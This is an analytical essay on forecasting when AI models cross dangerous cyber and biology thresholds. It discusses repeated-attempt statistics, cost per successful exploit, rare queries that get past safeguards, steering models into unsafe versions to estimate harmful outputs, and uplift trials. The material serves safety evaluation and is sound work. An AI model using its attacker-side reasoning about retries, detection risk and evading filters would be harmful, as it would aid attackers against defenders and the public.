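As with retries at a single step of an attack, a model that solves an item with probability *p* on each try has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries. For a whole test, *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) averages this chance over the items, so the result depends on how *p* varies between items as well as on its mean. As *k* grows, the easier items soon stop raising the result, because the model has almost certainly solved them. Items with a very low *p* add almost nothing to a benchmark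 average, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found that further gains depend on how many of them there are.

Current models differ in this way too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business software tasks, with 20 runs of each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89 percent of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of succeeding in all 20 runs was only 17.60 percent. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.31 percent, but second on succeeding in all 20 runs, at 46.89 percent. Even with only three runs per task, models' scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, fell by a factor of two to three when a task counted as solved only if every run succeeded, rather than at least one.

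### Improvement that leaves the score at zero

A model can become ten times better at a task without changing its test result.

| Success rate per try | Chance that 100 runs all fail | Chance of a success within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |
| 1% | 37% | Over 99.9% |

If a model's success rate on a task rises from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, a 100-run test will usually record no successes either before or after the increase. But for someone who can make a thousand attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once rises from about 10 percent to about 63 percent. Evaluators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success at the higher rate.

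The usual estimate of the probability of success within *k* tries doesn't help here, because it is zero whenever every run has failed, and so is its estimated standard error (*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, 2026). The formula also fails when *k* exceeds the number of runs, so 100 runs can't provide an estimate for 1,000 tries.

Rare successes can become common without a larger model. If a model solves more problems with many tries than with one, it can already produce some solutions that it usually misses. Developers can make those solutions more frequent with reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful attempts. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, 10,000 tries would give them about ten successes to reward. A forecaster who treats 0.1 percent as zero could be surprised by how much the model improves after a modest amount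 of extra training.

### One success or no fatal errors

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two measures for repeated runs: the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all *k* succeed. The first is relevant to an attacker who can retry and check the results, because one success is enough. The second is relevant to an agent acting alone for days, because it has to avoid every fatal error, such as destroying the only copy of its own files.

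A 10 percent success rate is alarming if an attacker has 50 tries, but reassuring if an agent must complete ten such tasks in a row to cause harm, because the chance of that is one in ten billion.

When benchmark scores are near the maximum, a small rise in the average can hide a large gain in an agent's ability to complete long tasks. Suppose an agent makes 500 decisions during an operation and has a 1 percent chance of a fatal error at each. It completes the operation less than 1 percent of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1 percent, it succeeds 61 percent of the time. A benchmark of single decisions would show a rise from 99 to 99.9 percent, which most people would take as a sign of saturation.

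*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as a separate quantity from average success. A model that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so a forecaster needs both numbers.

How many tries an attacker gets depends on how easy it is to check the results. Software favours attackers in this respect. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reliably separates real memory flaws from imagined ones, so a computer can sort through thousands of attempts. By contrast, a novice following faulty laboratory instructions might spend weeks on an experiment before it failed, and might not learn which step was wrong.

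If each failure carries a chance *d* of alerting the defenders and ending the whole campaign, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

p / (p + d(1 − p))

An attacker who succeeds on 1 percent of attempts and faces no risk of detection will succeed eventually if it keeps trying. If each failure carries a 5 percent risk of detection, the chance of succeeding before being detected drops to 17 percent. AISI notes that its two earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, so the detection risk *d* was in effect zero. Results from those ranges are better evidence about poorly defended networks than about well-defended ones.

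Attackers also have to pay for their failed attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with Irregular, recommends tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Runs in AISI's tests cost about $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, an attack that works 0.1 percent of the time would cost about $10,000 per success, and one that works 0.01 percent of the time would cost about $100,000. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance. If prices fall tenfold, an attack that was too expensive can become affordable even if the model's success rate stays the same.

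### Two working exploits, then 181

Anthropic repeatedly tested whether two models could write working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mozilla had since fixed the flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and achieved a partial result in 29 more attempts.

Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so we can't calculate its success rate or conclude from the counts that the improvement was 90-fold. The target was also a reduced version of the browser, without the sandbox and other defences that protect ordinary users.

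Anthropic described Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits on its own as near zero, which is fair as an average. If "several hundred" attempts means 400, the two successes give a rate of 0.5 percent. At that rate, ten runs would have had a 95 percent chance of showing no success, but an attacker who made 400 tries would have had an 86 percent chance of at least one working exploit against the same reduced target. The two successes were therefore a warning hidden by the rounded average, although a forecaster couldn't have predicted from them that the next model would succeed so often.

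In another Anthropic test, vulnerable targets were rare. Models made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, and testers graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control of the program's execution, on ten separate, fully patched targets, or 0.14 percent of the entry points. A random sample of 100 entry points would have had an 87 percent chance of missing all ten.

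### What a larger budget reveals

Evaluations usually stop when the model has used a set number of tokens. A low limit can hide an ability, just as too few runs can.

No model that AISI tested could finish its 32-step corporate attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. In April 2026, AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for this attack. The average number of steps Mythos Preview completed was still rising at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that the average for the newer version of the model was high but levelled off before 100 million tokens, short of all 32 steps. More tokens alone might not have made that version reliable.

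On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI illustrates the risk with a hypothetical model that has a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens. At 50 million, the same model might reach 30 percent, which could take it over a danger threshold. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling would add about 5.4 percentage points.

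A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person takes, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for weeks of work. If the budget stays fixed, models will eventually fail long tasks because they run out of tokens, and the measured trend will flatten even if their ability keeps growing.

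The token budget also changes the trend. On AISI's cyber tasks, the strongest models had a time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder reports that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. If these trends continue, the horizon will reach 16 hours in seven to nine months at the smaller budget and in eight to ten days at the larger one.

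I trust the direction of the difference more than its size because the exact figures are uncertain. In May 2026, AISI said that the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it had then. It also said that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons.

AISI kept the small budget so that it could compare models over time, which is reasonable for measuring progress. But a forecast of a threshold crossing should use the budget that a real attacker could afford, and almost anyone could afford a 50-million-token run, which costs $10 on average.

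Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

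Repeated attempts can help much more when they come with feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they weren't. Attackers often get this kind of feedback automatically, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

The same study counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs, to rule out lucky successes. That rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but an attacker may need only one lucky success. A task that a model solves 10 percent of the time would meet the rule in only 8 percent of five-run tests.

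### Forecasting the most dangerous query

So far the rare event has been a success among many tries at one task. When millions of people use a model, the rare event may instead be an unusually worded query that gets past the model's safeguards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a test of only hundreds of queries to predict how dangerous the worst query among many thousands will be.

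They start with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance *p* that the model responds to it with a particular harmful behaviour. They convert this into a score that has no upper or lower limit:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called Gumbel. If *S* is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then at the high end:

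log S = aψ + b

The constant *a* is negative, because fewer queries have higher scores. Among *n* queries, the most dangerous one should lie near the point where *S* is 1/*n*. Substituting that and solving for ψ gives:

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test, then put in the much larger *n* they expect after release.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the most dangerous has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The first represents the worst query in 100, and the second the worst in 1,000. Between them, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

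| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer could therefore learn from queries that had all seemed harmless that a serious failure was likely after release.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72 percent of the time and were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. Typical queries were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, which is the main reason to fit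 the line to only the ten highest scores. But one unusual query among those ten can tilt the whole line.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the remaining 28 percent must have been off by an average factor of at least 3,000. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was less than 2 percentage points.

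Even when each query is unlikely to cause harm, the total risk can be high. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 percent.

The method's main limitation for forecasting dangerous-capability thresholds is that it extrapolates over queries to a fixed model. A new model would have its own values of *a* and *b*, which the method doesn't predict. A developer can use it to help estimate how often a finished model will misbehave among a billion queries, but not to predict when a future model will first be able to help make a weapon. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, whereas real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails.

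Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, because calculating this chance takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers. For models trained to refuse, a low chance may also reflect good safeguards more than a lack of knowledge.

### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) addressed the amount of sampling needed to measure rare outputs. To show how much a single answer can miss, they first put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. On one try, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of them and Qwen to 63.9 percent, a gap of about 10 percentage points that the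 single-try scores did not show.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. An answer with a 10 percent chance in the unsafe version and a 0.01 percent chance in the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

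Because their estimates took less compute, Angell and colleagues could also test how much wording matters. They had another model write 25 versions of each request, without deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude between versions, in one case from about one in a million to 19 percent. An evaluator who tests one wording thoroughly could therefore still miss the danger. However, estimates from 30 percent of the rephrased requests predicted the worst risk among the other 70 percent well.

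The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often lack. The experiments covered single answers from models that didn't use step-by-step reasoning, which is very different from a cyberattack that takes millions of tokens. Making a model less cautious is also easier than making it more skilled. If a model knows how to do something but nearly always refuses, a less cautious version can reveal the ability. But if it succeeds rarely because the task is hard, evaluators would need some other change that makes success more common, and they may not know of one. Another AI model judged whether each answer was harmful using only the text, so some of the rare answers it flagged may contain mistakes that would make them useless in practice.

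## Thresholds defined by harm, not by a score

Whether a model's answer leads to harm depends on who reads it, what materials and equipment they can get, and who is trying to stop them. Biology thresholds describe what people succeed in doing with a model's help, so no test score marks the point where a model reaches one.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring harmful uplift as a ratio:

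U = performance with the model / performance without it

People in the comparison group can still use ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing.

The ratio depends on who uses the model as well as on the model itself. Suppose 1 percent of novices can complete a laboratory task unaided and 5 percent can with a model, while trained biologists go from 40 to 50 percent. *U* is 5 for the novices and 1.25 for the biologists, although the model's benchmark score is the same. The ratio also doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 percent is also fivefold, but among 10,000 people it would add 4 successes, while a rise from 1 to 5 percent would add 400.

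Defences can change how much harm a model could do without changing its score. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not cover the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, but a malicious contractor could have got more help from the same model than an ordinary customer could.

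### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks. The tasks used a harmless virus and together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

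The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and language models. The second group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. After four hours of training in using language models, all participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they received no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

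The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed it (5.2 percent), and five without (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the model group would have reversed the order.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), though it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, more people succeeded in the model group than in the internet group.

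Because so few people finished the later tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a slight reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling.

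The researchers chose these models because all of them did well on biology benchmarks. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice often can't. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

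How reassuring the trial is depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. If models had raised the completion rate for the core sequence fivefold, to about 33 percent, the trial would almost certainly have detected the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold effect as an example of the smallest that a safety study might need to detect, and the trial was large enough by that standard. But if doubling the rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, would already be dangerous, the trial was much too small. It would have needed 250 to 300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling with a one-sided test. OpenAI's threshold requires "meaningful" assistance, but OpenAI doesn't specify how large an increase that is.

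### What the trial leaves open about newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Models have improved since 2025, and so have the tools that connect them to laboratory software. If wrong DNA sequences were the main obstacle for many participants, a model that fixed them could sharply increase how many complete the whole task sequence, because those participants would already have the other subskills. Real attackers might also practise with a model for longer than four hours before starting.

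Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be in the real world. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous process. We therefore can't convert 5.2 percent into the chance that a novice could make a dangerous virus with a 2025 model, let alone a 2026 model.

Trials like this are also slow. Participants started work in June 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, almost eight months later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

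Developers have run quicker studies, most of which test written plans or answers. In Anthropic's studies of virus reconstruction, listed by Vaccaro and colleagues, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The listing gives no sample size for this apparently steady rise. On a different task, drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in another. That difference between two studies of the same model is almost as large as the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5 on virus reconstruction.

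Boston 25 News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its newer models, which is a weaker claim than saying that they can provide such help.

### Declared crossings since July 2025

Developers have to decide on safeguards before they have results like these. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 in May 2025, before it used these names, and called the step a "precautionary decision".

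The table lists the main declarations since then, as well as one decision that a model had not crossed.

| Date | Threshold | Model | Decision and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI High, biology | ChatGPT agent | Treated as crossed; precautionary |
| February 2026 | OpenAI High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as crossed; precautionary |
| April 2026 | Anthropic CB-1 | Claude Mythos Preview | Likely crossed; judgment from tests and experts |
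| June 2026 | Anthropic CB-2 | Claude Mythos 5 | Not crossed, despite significant uplift; judgment |
| August 2026 | OpenAI Critical, cyber | Astra | Unable to rule out |
| September 2026 | OpenAI Critical, cyber | Astra | Crossed; decision after further testing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic automated AI research | No single model | Crossed; expected future progress |

In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other tools, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards anyway. Hong's trial was under way that month. The trial's inconclusive result doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, because OpenAI had not claimed to have measured any uplift.

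OpenAI took the same approach to Astra in August 2026. It called its assessment preliminary and said it had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. Of the decisions in the table, the September one is the closest to a measured crossing. Testers can look directly for the working exploits and attacks that the Critical cyber threshold describes, whereas the biology thresholds describe what people could achieve.

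Anthropic also used tests to judge Mythos Preview, but they were not enough on their own. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the model's system card, the model gave specific, actionable information that could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August the company was still acting as though its models had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

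The CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 is the hardest to predict from a capability trend. Anthropic wrote in the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A forecaster who had correctly predicted that ability could still have been wrong about the CB-2 decision.

### When developers reword the threshold

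A forecast can also fail because the developer changes the threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged its models against reworded thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. The weapons threshold, CB-2, had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. The Next Web reports that it now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in the Risk Report that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant actors without meeting the new threshold.

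A model can help a great deal without replacing an expert. It might halve the time a team of specialists needs for a project that would still fail without them. Such a model would have been much closer to crossing the threshold under the old wording, although that wording also required the help to involve novel weapons.

Anthropic revised the threshold on May 26 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* change log), two weeks before it published its finding about Mythos 5. The new wording may well describe the most serious danger better, but thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that it covers only replacing experts and leaves out other ways a model could help. He expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it if the model seems dangerous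 but doesn't meet the wording. If he is right, a forecaster has to predict what will worry the developer as well as what the model will be able to do.

The meaning of the automated research threshold has also changed. In February 2026, it referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic found that this could be read as either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and clarified in April that it meant the second. The August report used a more detailed version that specifies which rates of progress to compare.

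The difference between the two readings is large. In Anthropic's example, effective scale grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year with double the rate of progress. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, and algorithmic efficiency therefore grew ninefold instead of threefold while computing power still only tripled, effective scale would grow 27-fold. Progress would then be only 1.5 times as fast as normal.

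Even when a threshold's wording is settled, someone has to decide what caused any acceleration. According to *Section 2* of the same online summary, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's capabilities were above the previous trend but attributed the gain to advances by human researchers. It therefore judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. In August it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By then, its clearest tests had saturated, so they no longer measured gains in capability.

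Anthropic had already acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

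The date on which a developer declares that a threshold has been crossed can shift by years depending on how sure the developer wants to be. Suppose evaluators forecast the crossing date as a normal distribution centered on mid-2028, with a standard deviation of one year, and get no new evidence. A developer that declares a crossing once it is 10 percent likely to have happened would do so in March 2027. One that waits until it is 90 percent likely would do so in October 2029, about two and a half years later.

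Forecasting when a developer will declare a threshold crossed therefore partly means forecasting the developer's judgment. Company policies and past decisions can help predict that judgment, but they are little help in predicting when a model will first have the ability. Using the dates in the table to estimate the pace of AI progress would mix changes in the models with changes in the developers' caution.

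### Estimating harm from a score

If someone could estimate how much harm to expect from a model with a given score, forecasters would at least have a target score to extrapolate towards. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capability, which is only one source of risk. They instead propose modeling how capability leads to harm.

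Their method starts with a scenario, such as a particular kind of criminal attacking a particular kind of company. Experts estimate the risk without AI, then estimate how it would change if a model reached various benchmark scores. In simplified form, the expected damage per year is:

Damage = N × A × P × D

Expected damage per year is *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*, where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from one success. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. Expected damage is then $20 million a year. If experts think that models above a certain score would double the number of attempts and triple the success rate, their estimate rises to $120 million a year.

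A regulator could then set a limit on damage and work backwards to a score. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation regulators have long records of flights and accidents, while Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm traceable to AI. They use expert estimates instead, which they combine by computer simulation, and are also exploring language models as estimators.

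Errors in the estimates multiply. If experts can estimate each of the four quantities only to within a factor of three either way, and their errors are independent, the estimate of total damage is uncertain by a factor of about nine either way. If models' progress doubles expected damage every year, a ninefold error shifts the forecast date for reaching the limit by more than three years. The shift would be larger if the errors were all in the same direction.

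For Hong's trial, subject specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core sequence. The second figure was about five times too high. Experts can also underestimate models, as AISI did when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass its Zero Energy cyber range.

Risk models are still useful for identifying where experts disagree. Two people who agree on an AI model's skill may disagree about how many criminals would use it, and more capability tests won't settle that. In cybersecurity, analysts can also check a risk model's predictions against actual losses. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, something in it is wrong. Analysts can hardly do this for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare. That rarity puts an upper limit on the past risk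 but is little help in predicting how a better AI model would change it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to keep up with new models. Researchers would measure uplift in human trials for some models, then fit an equation that predicts it from benchmark scores:

U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + …

Each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is how much uplift changes with that score. For biology, the benchmarks might include exams and instruction-following tests. A developer could use the equation to screen each minor new version and run another human trial only if predicted uplift passed a set limit.

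The proposal makes sense for small updates, but there are too few trials to fit the equation for larger changes. Anthropic's virus-reconstruction results cover three models. An equation with two benchmarks and a constant has three coefficients, so it would normally fit those three results perfectly even if neither benchmark were related to uplift. If uplift rises sharply once a model masters a particular subskill, results from models that lack it can't show where the rise begins.

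The trials also have to use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that uplift on a substitute should have a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the real task. At that minimum, uplift on the substitute would account for only about 6 percent of the variation in uplift on the real task. An equation could therefore predict the next trial's result accurately and still provide little information about harm.

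### The case for declaring a crossing early

Anthropic once tried to build a measured margin into its policy, with tests meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish this margin, because it could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

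When tests can't establish a margin, a developer can justify acting before it has proof. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost *F*, failing to protect a dangerous model would cost *M*, and the probability that the model is dangerous is *p*. The expected cost of declaring a crossing is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of not declaring one is *pM*. Declaring is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

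If a missed danger would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of danger passes 5 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise argue that in uplift studies, overlooking a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. For a threshold that involves thousands of deaths, the ratio could be far above 19.

If a developer had released a model when Hong's trial began and waited for the published result before adding safeguards, people could have used the unprotected model for almost eight months. Even then, the result's uncertainty interval would have included a doubling of success. Early safeguards are also practical. Anthropic says that its stronger protections proved feasible and that other companies adopted similar ones.

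The main objection is that false alarms also do harm. Anthropic's newer safeguards restrict a wide range of biological research questions that could serve medicine as well as weapons, so some legitimate researchers lose help. As models improve, there may be more and more dangers that developers can't rule out, and a declaration that covers every strong model no longer separates the dangerous ones from the rest. Developers will also be tempted to loosen a threshold that has become burdensome, which is why thezvi wants them to accept some real hardship before changing one in response to a pending event.

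Developers could still act early and give forecasters more information by publishing a probability with each declaration. "We cannot rule it out" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. If OpenAI had given a figure for Astra in August 2026 and another in September, outsiders could have seen how much the extra testing changed its estimate.

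## Whether trends across released models predict a crossing

A developer that can't measure harm directly can still track a quantity that rises from one generation of models to the next, and plan for the date when it becomes dangerously high. The two main candidates are a general capability index and a measure of one hazard, such as the length of cyber tasks a model can complete.

### How the general index works

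Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from scores on 41 benchmarks. A model needs scores on at least four. The calculation gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the curve from item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single items. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 12 percent, one at 150 should score 50, and one at 160 should score 88. Between 170 and 180 the score rises only from 98 to 99.8 percent, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish between models that strong.

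Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them have scores on benchmarks from both periods, and these shared results put all the models on one scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model's index can shift slightly when new results arrive, because Epoch AI fits all the data together.

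The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. When the index was new, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results.

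Scores began rising faster in 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April 2024 would have expected a score of 150 in early 2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, almost 18 months sooner.

The shape of the trend since then is also unclear. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and three other measures, and tested each curve on later models. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks on which models get five tries, showed no acceleration.

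### Whether hazardous skills follow general ability

The index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges. The index can therefore predict cyber ability only if cyber ability rises and falls with general ability.

There is good evidence, though indirect, that trends across released models predict a crossing. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, cite an earlier finding by Ruan and colleagues that a single general factor explains around 80 percent of the variance in benchmark scores. The other 20 percent still leaves room for surprises. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, knowing the general factor would still leave a standard deviation of about 9 points. The evidence is indirect because the finding comes from ordinary benchmarks, not tests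 of hazardous capabilities.

AISI regards the cyber skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The table compares models' general index with their scores on AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attack scenarios.

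| Model | General index | AISI expert tasks | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 152.6 | – | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 48.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 52.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | – | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 71.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 | – | 36.7% |

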